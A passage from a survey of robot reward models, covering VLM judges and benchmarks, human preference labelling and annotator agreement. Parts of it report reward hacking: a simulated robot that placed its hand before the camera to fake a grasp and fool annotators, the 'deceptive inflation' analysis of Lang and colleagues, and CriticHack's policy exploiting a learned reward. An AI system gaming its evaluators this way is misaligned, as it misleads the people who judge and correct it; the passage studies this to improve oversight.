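If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means 82% of the pairs are in the right order, compared with about 66% for a τ of 0.31. VOC hardly changed across the first three versions, although the third was far better at telling success from failure. Comparisons helped even without any failed attempts, presumably because rewound videos and mismatched instructions already served as examples of worse attempts. The last row suggests that the general knowledge in a pretrained VLM is essential for new scenes.

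RoboReward's best version reached a τ of 0.50 on the same recordings. Robometer trained on RoboReward's data reached 0.55, so both the method and the larger dataset seem to contribute.

When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues let a real robot practise for up to 45 minutes, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's scores and to 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each rate comes from 20 trials of the same task.

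Robometer can judge only what the camera shows, so it may miss a weak grip until the object slips. It uses eight frames, so it can also miss a brief event in a long task. The researchers expect it to miss rare kinds of failure too.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

A developer who wants both grades and comparisons can ask a strong VLM for each, but the two often conflict. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade robot videos and compare them in pairs, and do the same for written answers to questions about the videos. On 20.15% of the pairs, the output that won the comparison had the lower grade. A model trained on both the grades and the comparisons gets contradictory labels for those pairs.

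Their repair keeps the comparisons and changes the grades as little as possible. Within each group of outputs, it minimises

sum of (new grade − old grade)²

on the condition that grades never fall as one moves from the worst output to the best. Suppose four attempts, A, B, C and D, have grades of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them B, D, A, C from worst to best. In that order the grades are 1, 3, 2 and 5. D has a higher grade than A even though A won their comparison, so the method replaces both grades with their average, 2.5, and rounds it up to 3. The final grades are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

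The repair removes all conflicts from the training data by construction, because tied grades don't count as a conflict. Wang and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are right, the new grades (before rounding) are at least as close to the truth as the old ones. If the comparisons are biased, the repair carries that bias into the grades.

The researchers first trained their 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the labels that the repair had left unchanged, then used reinforcement learning on the changed ones. This mainly improved consistency. The model's grades and comparisons agreed with each other 71.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a model that imitated the original, conflicting labels. Accuracy rose only from 77.1% to 78.0%, and without the reinforcement learning it was 76.6%.

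The choice to trust comparisons is based on a test against human judgements of 1,000 random examples. The model's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.55 with people's judgements, compared with 0.42 for its grades. RoboReward's correlations were 0.49 for comparisons and 0.38 for grades, and comparisons also matched people's judgements better than grades for every other model tested.

One likely reason is that coarse grades often tie, as they did for generated images. Judges may also differ in what they mean by a 3. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and correlations for two different kinds of answer aren't strictly comparable. It also doesn't show how useful the model is for training robots, because the researchers tried its scores on generated robot videos, not a physical robot.

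### A benchmark of natural failures

In November 2026 Liang, Lin and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model detects the moment when a real robot loses progress. None of the tests above measures this. The benchmark has 1,117 videos of learned policies running on real robots, covering 52 tasks and five embodiments, with up to three cameras per attempt. All the failures happened naturally.

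Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition stopped being met. A set of rules turned these marks into a curve that rises and falls with the state of the task. The annotators also recorded whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. The view was sufficient in 715 videos, partly sufficient in 374, and insufficient in 28.

Four sets of videos each separate real success from something that usually accompanies it:

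- In the first, the robot makes the right movements without the right effect. For example, it sweeps a rag across the table and the stain remains.
- In the second, it handles the wrong object, chooses the wrong destination or does things in the wrong order.
- In the third, it achieves something and then undoes it.
- In the fourth, the camera misses the decisive part of the scene.

The researchers tested 27 evaluators. Nineteen were specialised models (including Robometer and the smaller RoboReward), seven were general-purpose VLMs, and one outputs probabilities for fixed answers.

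The best evaluators ranked finished attempts well. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, and 44% for a random choice. Final scores also helped identify successful attempts. Among the 10% of attempts that each model scored highest, all of Robometer's and 93% of RoboReward's were fully successful, whereas 47% would be in a random selection.

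Some evaluators, however, often gave failed attempts high scores. In the first two sets, the share of failed attempts that scored as high as a typical success at the same task was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, two other specialised models.

### Noticing lost progress

To test scores over time, the researchers looked at each second in which the state of the task changed and checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. There were 17,381 such changes, and 1,702 of them were falls. Precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator caught. F1 combines them:

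F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives results for single camera views. The general-purpose VLMs saw all the frames in order and gave each one a completion score.

| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's τ | Precision on falls | Recall on falls | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
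| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| A clock | 1.00 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Even the best evaluator missed about three quarters of falls. Always answering "falling" would give an F1 of 0.18. Robometer scored only slightly higher, and RoboReward scored lower. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its output stayed the same 73% of the time. Yet it was among the best at filtering finished attempts, so a model can evaluate results well without tracking progress well. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than smaller ones.

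General-purpose VLMs caught falls in task progress caused by dropped objects far more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would produce by chance, but they barely exceeded that rate when the robot put an object in the wrong place. A drop is an obvious setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like success unless the judge checks it against the instruction. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion.

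Some of these misses are less serious than they look. About half of the falls occur when the robot fails at a step and the rules remove the credit they gave while it was trying. An evaluator that never gave this credit has none to remove, but the test still counts a miss. The 66 falls that mark undone achievements all come from seven attempts, so the evidence on them is thin. Robometer caught 55% of these falls and RoboReward caught none.

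The researchers also used 131 attempts that had setbacks or ended unfinished to check whether scores followed the state of the task or elapsed time. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the state of the task in most of these attempts.

The results also depend on how the question is posed. When the general-purpose VLMs were given only two moments, one second apart, and asked which was closer to the goal, all seven detected more falls but raised more false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol's recall rose from 24% to 36%, while its precision fell from 74% to 33%.

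### When the camera doesn't show enough

None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that they couldn't see the robot's hand, as a person could. When a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer and did not show the placement. A training system that received the wrist-camera score would treat the success as a failure.

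Across the benchmark, hiding decisive evidence lowered performance for 24 of the 26 evaluators that could work from a single camera. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose VLMs still reported progress 55% to 99% of the time when asked to compare two moments.

This last result partly reflects the prompt, which allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer. When the same VLMs scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant on these views, which is sensible when nothing is visible. The experiment shows that current interfaces don't allow for missing evidence, but it leaves open whether the models would recognise it if a developer gave them the option to report it.

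More cameras help when a model can combine them. With three synchronised views of 205 clips, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 on falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51 in comparisons of two moments. Robo-Dopamine, a specialised model designed for several cameras, also improved, but its judgements depended on which camera came first. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

These weaknesses matter less when choosing the best of several finished attempts or discarding bad recordings from a dataset, because these uses require only a good final ranking, which the best evaluators already provide. Rewarding a robot moment by moment is riskier, because training will push the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite CriticHack, in which training against a fixed learned reward increased both successful attempts and attempts with the wrong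 object.

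## How people judge robot behaviour

Most labels that train robot reward models record whether the robot completed its task. Judging how well it moved still takes a person, who usually watches two recordings and picks one. Christiano and colleagues set this pattern in 2017, using clips of one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, taking three to five seconds over each.

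Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest clip length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a moment to work out what was happening.

With about 700 human comparisons, simulated robots learned to walk, hop and balance nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. On one task, with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. People also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which the simulator had no reward. Most of these robots were simple bodies seen from the side, so a viewer could see nearly everything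 that mattered.

### A grasp that only looked real

It is harder to judge how a robot hand handles objects. OpenAI's announcement of the same work describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The annotators had one camera view and could not judge depth, so they approved the pose and training reinforced it. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. The lines removed this illusion, but a single camera might still allow others.

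Researchers mostly share such cases as anecdotes, so it is hard to say how common they are. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of unexpected behaviour, including AI that got past human oversight on physical manipulation tasks.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when judges see only part of the situation. In their model, the judge watches a recording, forms a belief about what really happened, and values the attempt accordingly. The value that the judge perceives is then

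apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Training on the judge's choices raises a policy's apparent value. If the resulting policy looks better than the best available one but is truly worse, the judge must be overestimating it more, underestimating it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up some real performance to make its good work more visible.

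Three invented policies for the grasping task show both effects. The figures are percentages of attempts.

| Policy | Real grasps | Fakes that the judge accepts | Real grasps that the judge misses | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps normally | 70 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Holds each object up to the camera and drops some | 65 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Usually puts its hand in front of the object | 10 | 70 | 0 | 80 |

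Training would favour the third policy, which is the worst. If the judge learned to spot the fakes, training would favour the second, which is still slightly worse than the first.

More labels from the same judge would not help, because the errors are systematic. Lang and colleagues show that developers can sometimes recover the true values from such labels if they know what the judge can see and what the judge believes about the rest. In other cases, different reward functions fit the labels equally well, no matter how many labels developers collect. Developers will rarely know a judge's beliefs exactly, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies when a looser description is enough. For a robot, a second camera is often a simpler remedy, and it also helps the automated judges that mistake a blocked view for a failure.

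### What a choice between clips means

A judge who sees everything can still mean different things by choosing a clip. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward earned within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. They propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible:

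regret = V(start) − [reward earned in the clip + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward that the robot could still collect from a given situation. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in the other three steps away.

| Clip | Reward earned | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
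| Three steps away from the goal | −3 | −5 | −8 | 6 |

Both clips earn −3, so the summed-reward assumption predicts that people will choose each half of the time. But almost anyone watching would choose the first clip. If regret replaces reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance of that choice is σ(6 − 0), or 99.8%.

Knox and colleagues showed people clips of a simple delivery game on a grid and asked which they preferred. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did. The researchers also proved that, with unlimited labels, a model based on regret can recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas a model based on summed reward sometimes can't.

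A developer who assumes summed reward may still get a useful reward model. In the example, each step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and each step away has a regret of 2. A model that adds up step scores can fit people's choices by scoring these steps 0 and −2, and a robot trained on those scores would still walk to the goal. But the scores would measure how much worse each step was than the best alternative, a quantity called the advantage, rather than the step's reward. Knox and colleagues analyse this confusion in a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023). Since the best alternative depends on the surroundings, such scores may mislead a robot whose goal or workspace has changed.

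The regret model also makes the strong assumption that the judge knows what the best behaviour would have been. This is easy to know on a small grid, but few people know the best way for a two-fingered gripper to fold a towel. They may instead compare the robot with what a person would do, or with the other clip. Comparing whole attempts at the same task avoids part of the problem because neither recording stops halfway, but it takes longer, and a long attempt gives people more to disagree about.

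### One verdict on several qualities

Suppose attempt A is faster and attempt B is gentler. If half of the annotators care most about speed and half about gentleness, the labels split evenly. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) is one half, so the reward model learns a difference of zero, as it would for two identical attempts. If 60% of the annotators prefer speed, the difference becomes log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. This number depends on who did the labelling and doesn't measure how much faster A was.

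Separate questions preserve this information. If 90% of people say that A is faster and 90% say that B is gentler, the model learns a difference of 2.2 on speed and −2.2 on care. A developer can then decide how to balance the two.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name the qualities themselves. They give the example of a robot that has to plate a piece of toast. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People asked for an overall winner have no obvious way to choose. The method has four steps:

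1. Annotators watch recordings of two whole attempts side by side. For each criterion, they mark the better attempt or declare the two equal.
2. A VLM with 4 billion parameters learns to score attempts. It receives a question that names the criterion, such as "What is the score for speed?", and frames from two cameras. It produces a score at each moment from everything shown so far, and the sum is the attempt's score on that criterion.
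3. The trained reward model scores all the recorded attempts on a chosen list of criteria. For each criterion, the researchers subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, so that 0 means typical and 2 means unusually good.
4. The policy learns to reproduce the actions in each recording, given the instruction and the recording's scores as text. A user then asks for high scores.

The robot makes new attempts, and the cycle can begin again. The reward model's loss is the usual one, added up over the criteria:

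loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred | criterion) − r(rejected | criterion))

The preferred attempt can differ from one criterion to the next. The sum excludes criteria marked as equal. Because the criterion is ordinary text, a single model can treat "speed" and "fast" as related, which matters when people choose their own words. For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs and gave 1,477 labels under 41 criterion names.

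The last step also uses poor attempts. An attempt in which the robot grabs the toast with its gripper gives the policy an example of a low hygiene score, and perhaps of a high speed score. In a simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When Torne and colleagues asked for a fast placement on the right peg, a combination missing from the recordings, the policy took about 253 time steps, compared with about 392 for a policy trained on overall verdicts.

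The table shows each method's average success rate, in per cent, across four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 trials per task. The two methods based on overall verdicts train the policy in the same way, but with a single score. One of them received extra pairs to make up for having only one label per pair.

| Method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube in the requested bowl | Average |
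|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
| Overall verdicts, same pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall verdicts, extra pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

The new method's average is 38 percentage points above that of the best alternative, which used no preferences. The cube task inflates this lead because the researchers designed it to test whether a user can redirect the policy, and a single overall score can't specify a bowl. Without that task, the averages are 73% for the new method, 40% for imitation with successful attempts and 39% for overall verdicts with extra pairs. The gain is still large, although with 20 trials the toast and shorts results are uncertain by about 10 points.

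In simulation the advantage was less consistent. On a task of sorting two objects in the right order, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall verdicts with matching labels, a difference well within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues averaged the separate scores into one and trained the policy by a different method, success fell to 18%. The different training method may explain some of that drop, but the result suggests that good labels are not enough if the policy can't use them.

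It is also unclear how much letting annotators choose their own criteria helped. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for every real task except the toast. But elsewhere the paper describes annotators writing their own criteria for the shorts, moving from whether each fold happened at all to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for asking people about several qualities than for letting them choose those qualities.

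Each label took about 54% as long as an overall verdict, because a single viewing produces several labels. However, a pair with five labels takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one verdict, so a developer with a fixed budget gets more detail about fewer attempts.

### How often people agree

Separate criteria only help if people understand them in the same way. In *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers compared three-second clips of simulated walking robots on named attributes. The instructions defined most of these precisely. Speed, for example, meant the distance covered to the right. "Humanness" meant how much the robot moved like a person. Three annotators later returned to judge the same 100 pairs of clips. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which all three gave the same answer, first for all pairs and then without those marked as equal.

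| Attribute | All pairs | Without pairs marked equal |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84 | 99 |
| Stride length | 81 | 93 |
| Preference for one leg | 79 | 97 |
| Torso height | 77 | 91 |
| Humanness | 72 | 86 |

Agreement was lowest on humanness, the vaguest attribute. For the other attributes, most of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to count. The simulator's speed measurements support this. People's labels matched them 86% of the time overall and 97% of the time once Dong and colleagues excluded the pairs marked as equal, so people rarely thought that the slower robot was faster.

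Humanness was also harder for a model to learn than speed. When the researchers cut the training labels from 3,200 to 800, accuracy on humanness fell from 87.6% to 79.3%, while accuracy on speed stayed at about 92%. A developer who wants robots to move naturally or reassuringly will probably need more labels than one who wants them to move fast.

People's overall judgements of robots that handle objects can also be fairly consistent. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three people to choose the better of two simulated attempts based on smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force. All three agreed on 78.5% of 200 pairs from a standard simulator and on 80% of 200 pairs from a simulator matched to a real robot. The annotators could not declare a tie, so random choices would have been unanimous 25% of the time.

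Any two of the three annotators agreed on about 86% of the pairs, well above the 65.3% for ImageReward's annotators, but some of the robot pairs were probably easy. In 67 of every 200 pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed. If everyone agreed on all of those, the annotators were unanimous on only 68% to 70% of the rest, where both robots succeeded or both failed. Human judgement adds most to a simple record of success on these remaining pairs.

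The list of criteria may also have raised agreement by giving annotators the same things to look for. High agreement means that they applied the instructions in similar ways. It doesn't guarantee that they would have chosen those criteria themselves, or that they correctly judged things that are hard to see, such as force.

### Helping people notice more

Some projects try to improve judgements by changing what annotators do or see. Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, collected 8,749 comparisons of simulated robots from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants first had to judge at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. Someone who guessed would pass about 5% of the time. For every later pair, they first described in writing what each robot had done, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

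Jangir and colleagues report that the written explanations made the judgements more accurate, though they don't say by how much. Writing an explanation may help simply because a person has to watch both videos to describe them. The quiz excludes people who aren't paying attention, but its pairs differ so clearly that passing it is weak evidence that a person can judge close cases.

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, first studied how people decide which robot behaviour they prefer. Twelve people, most of whom knew little about robotics, compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm moved a can from one table to another. They then watched recordings of their own screens and explained their choices.

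All the participants put either safety or efficiency first. Safety included collisions and how close the can came to the edge of the table, while efficiency included speed and path length. Many also mentioned smooth movement or the angle of the can when they discussed particular videos, but gave such qualities less weight when asked about their priorities. People's stated priorities may therefore differ from what they react to.

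The interviews revealed three difficulties:

- People had to decide what mattered before they knew what the robot could do. One participant treated knocking over a can as a serious fault, then saw that the robot could still pick it up and changed his mind. His earlier labels followed a different rule from his later ones.
- They missed details. One participant failed to notice a small collision between the can and the table. Nobody could see contact force or power use, though participants said that they would consider both if they had the information.
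- They got bored. One described the work as "incredibly tedious".

The labelling system that Lyu and colleagues then built, also called FARPLS, addresses each of these. It starts with pairs that differ widely, so that people quickly see the range of behaviour. It adds buttons that jump to collisions and other important moments, and a chart of the feature on which an attempt differs most from the rest. The chart can show contact force, which the simulator records but the video can't show. The system also repeats an earlier pair from time to time, and suggests a break if the person gives a different answer.

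In a test, 21 people used this system and 21 used an ordinary one that showed two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. All the attempts succeeded, so the choice depended only on how the robot moved.

| Measure | Ordinary system | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Average time per pair | 11.7 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
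| Mental effort, out of 7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The differences in consistency and time are statistically significant, but those in confidence and effort are not. People using the ordinary system contradicted themselves on about twice as many of the repeated pairs as the other group, yet they were about as sure of their judgements. Both groups were also equally unsure whether they had overlooked anything. Annotators' confidence is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their labels.

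People may have answered more consistently because the aids helped them see each attempt more fully. The aids may also have drawn everyone's attention to whatever the chart displayed, so that people repeated their answers because they were reading the same chart twice. A developer who chooses which features to highlight partly determines which preferences people express. The two systems also selected pairs differently, which could have affected consistency, and the experiment didn't test the aids separately. To find out whether the labels were better, someone would have to check them against known facts, such as which attempt had more collisions, or use them to train a robot.

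### Mistakes and personal preferences

Asking people the same question again can also help to separate mistakes from differences in taste, as it could for generated images. If people differed only through occasional mistakes, two people would agree about as often as one person repeats their own earlier answer, which was 79% of the time with the ordinary system in the FARPLS study. If different people agreed on only 65% of the same pairs, the 14-point gap would suggest that they want different things. Memory could exaggerate the gap, because some people will remember their first answer and repeat it.

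In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people considered the same 1,800 scenes and chose what a robot should do in each. Every scene had five reasonable actions. People could select more than one if they liked them equally, and they chose 2.24 on average. Each person also answered 20 questions twice without being told which were repeats. The researchers used the repeats to measure each person's reliability and gave more weight in the overall results to people who answered more consistently.

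The participants also completed a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality and experience with robots. Zhang and colleagues gave this information to VLMs and tested whether it helped them predict each person's choices. One 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100. This suggests that some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than carelessness.

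The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers report results for the selection of questionnaire data that performed best for each combination of person and model, which makes any method look better. They also chose the ten of twenty volunteers whose questionnaire answers differed most, so the group is probably more varied than ten people chosen at random.

The study also asked people to choose written actions for a pictured scene, rather than to judge a robot they had watched move. Someone who wants a robot to offer help unasked may have no view on how fast its arm should swing. A similar study of movement would show several people the same recordings and repeat some later. It could also ask about speed and care separately. Two people might agree that one attempt is faster and the other gentler but prefer different ones, and the separate labels would show that neither had made a mistake.

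### Judging in person

A person watching a robot in the same room gets information that a recording leaves out. In RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, evaluators run the robots themselves. They choose a task, arrange the objects, run two policies on the task without knowing which is which, and then say which did better. Evaluators at seven academic institutions made more than 600 comparisons of seven policies.

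An evaluator in the room can look behind the gripper, and would soon notice if it was only hovering in front of an object. They can also hear a motor strain and pick up the object afterwards to check for damage. But each in-person comparison requires a robot and someone to reset the scene, which helps explain why RobotArena ∞ could collect about 14 times as many judgements from simulated videos. Video viewers can also replay the moment of contact. The judges differ as well. People who work in robotics laboratories may notice faults that the public would miss, and may be more comfortable near a fast-moving arm.

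Li (2015), in *The Benefit of Being Physically Present*, reviewed 33 experiments on social robots and found that people generally viewed robots more positively, and found them more persuasive, when the robots were in the room rather than on a screen. However, Woods, Walters and colleagues (2006), in *Methodological Issues in HRI*, compared live trials with video and found that people had largely the same preferences about which direction a robot should approach them from. These findings are compatible, since presence could change how strongly people react without changing which option they prefer.

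Neither result shows whether video is good enough for judging comfort and safety around a robot that handles objects. Torne and colleagues mention that a robot setting a table should avoid pointing a knife at someone nearby, but their tasks involve only objects. A viewer can recognise on a screen that pointing the knife is wrong. It is harder to tell from a small video whether a slightly fast or close movement feels threatening, and viewers may accept behaviour that they would dislike beside them. Virtual reality could restore depth and a sense of distance without putting anyone at risk.

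People can't see how hard a gripper is squeezing, whether they watch through a headset or sit beside the robot. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to consider force, but had them judge it from visible effects such as wobbling or slipping. A firm grip on a steel can and a dangerous grip on a person's wrist might look equally steady. Force sensors can measure the force, and a labelling system could display their readings next to the video, as FARPLS does with measurements from its simulator. People would still have to decide how much force is acceptable.

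## Using vision-language models to judge robots

Judging robots takes people time, whereas a vision-language model (VLM) can process thousands of recordings. It has already learned what an open drawer or a folded towel looks like from pictures, video and text on the web. If that were enough to judge robots, developers could train and compare them without collecting any human labels of physical behaviour.

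A vision-language model can tell from a single picture whether a drawer is open. To judge whether the robot opened the drawer without yanking the handle or knocking something over, the model has to follow the movement and weigh faults as people would.

### Comparing two pictures of a scene

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, kept Christiano and colleagues' method but had a VLM make the comparisons. The only human input for a new task is a short description of the goal. The method repeats five steps:

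1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the system stores pictures of the scene.
2. The system draws two stored pictures at random. The VLM describes each one and compares how well they achieve the goal.
3. The VLM reads its own analysis and gives a label: 0 if the first picture is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if it sees no difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1.
4. A reward model learns from the remaining pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that it can score any single picture.
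5. The system rescores all of the robot's past experience with the new reward model, and the policy trains on these scores.

Reinforcement learning needs a score at every step. The reward model provides these scores, so the VLM is only needed for a limited number of comparisons, which saves compute.

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, opening a drawer and folding a cloth. They used Gemini Pro and GPT-4V, which are now long out of date. On six of the tasks, the robots learned at least as well as robots trained on comparisons computed from the true reward. When the VLM instead gave each picture a score between 0 and 1, the robots did worse on every task. For the drawer, most of these scores were apparently 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 throughout.

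These results are weak evidence of how well a VLM judges behaviour, because it saw only one image at a time and couldn't tell how the robot had reached that state. In the three tasks with a simulated robot arm, the researchers also made the arm transparent to keep the VLM's attention on the object. A robot that yanked the drawer open would have looked the same as one that eased it open. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) adapts the method to use the first, middle and last frames of each clip, on the grounds that one frame can't represent behaviour accurately.

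The labels can also depend heavily on the order of the pictures. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a VLM compared pairs of pictures in both orders, giving 10,000 labels for each task. On all four tasks from Meta-World, the benchmark that supplied RL-VLM-F's robot-arm tasks, at least 80% of the labels favoured the second picture. A judge that ignored the order would favour it half the time. If there were no ties, at least 60% of the pairs received contradictory verdicts, and accuracy can't exceed 70%. Random ordering turns this bias into noise, but a reward model then needs many more labels to learn the same thing.

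### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, asked a VLM for a progress score at each moment. When they showed it the frames in order, its scores rose steadily whatever the robot did, much as a clock would. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes this clue by shuffling the frames:

1. The system takes 30 frames from the recording.
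2. The VLM receives the instruction and the first frame, marked as the starting point. Without this anchor, a recording of a robot opening a drawer could equally be a recording of one closing it.
3. The VLM receives the frames in random order and gives each a completion percentage. It can use all the frames and its own earlier answers.
4. The system puts the scores back in chronological order.

Suppose the VLM gets frames from seconds 6, 2, 8 and 4, and scores them 70, 20, 40 and 50. In chronological order the scores are 20, 50, 70 and 40, which suggests that the robot lost progress after second 6.

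Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC) to test GVL. VOC is more informative for GVL than for models that see frames in order, because a model can't get a high score by counting shuffled frames. On RT-1, a collection of robot demonstrations, Gemini 1.5 Pro's VOC averaged 0.74 with GVL and −0.08 when it scored each frame separately. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, GVL's median VOC was only 0.12. Giving the model one example recording of the same task, with progress labels, raised the median to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task also worked as examples.

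GVL can also help detect failure. A failed attempt often contains repeated movements and similar-looking frames, which are hard to put in order. When Ma and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if its VOC was above 0.5, they were right 71% of the time in simulation, compared with 62% when they asked the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. But this test measures how orderly an attempt looks, so a robot that smoothly puts away the wrong object might pass. The test might also fail a robot that wipes or stirs correctly, because those movements have no unique order.

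Using the scores for training gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained a real robot on demonstrations, using the scores to give more weight to the most productive moments. Over ten trials per task, the robot's success rate rose on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one and fell on two. In those two, the camera view showed too little detail to track progress.

### How closely newer judges match people

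Later VLMs recognise success fairly well. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 real-robot recordings, half of them successful, from 32 frames each. It matched the human label on 78, compared with the 50 it would have matched by always giving the same answer.

More favourable evidence comes from R2S-Eval, in which Wang and colleagues tested eight open VLMs on pairs of simulated attempts that three people had also compared. Each VLM first writes a separate description of each recording, covering smoothness, continuity, progress and visible signs of contact and effort. It then compares only the two descriptions, so any fault they leave out can't affect the verdict.

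On pairs of recordings from a standard simulator, the VLMs agreed with the majority of the annotators 78% to 87% of the time. On pairs from a simulator matched to a real robot, they agreed 88.5% to 93% of the time. Individual annotators matched the majority about 93% of the time on both sets, although each annotator's vote counts towards that majority. When the researchers swapped the order of the recordings, the VLMs made the same choice 91.5% of the time.

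The second set was probably easier. Three of its six policies succeeded on 58% to 65% of their attempts and the other three on fewer than 6%, so in many pairs one robot probably did much better than the other. If the VLMs and the annotators correctly judged every pair in the first set where only one robot succeeded, the VLMs matched the majority on about 74% of the remaining pairs, where both robots succeeded or both failed, and the annotators on about 89%.

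That may still be good enough for comparing policies, because errors on single pairs can cancel out over thousands of comparisons. The VLMs' rankings of the six policies had an average correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by success on the real robot. Errors that are always in the same direction are a bigger problem for training.

### Where judges and people disagree

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, looked for such errors across a wider range of real tasks. They used 723 tasks from RoboArena, whose evaluators score attempts from 0 to 100, with two to six attempts per task. They tested three reward models:

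- ReWiND, which they trained on successful demonstrations and artificial failures made from them.
- GVL, with GPT-5 as the VLM.
- Robo-Dopamine, a VLM with extra training on progress labels, which receives three camera views and a picture of the finished task.

For each attempt, they added up the scores that the model gave over time. They then compared attempts at the same task, leaving out pairs with equal human scores:

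accuracy = pairs that the model and the person put in the same order / all pairs

The table gives the range across the three models. Guessing would score 50%. The other 151 tasks involved pushing, opening or stacking things.

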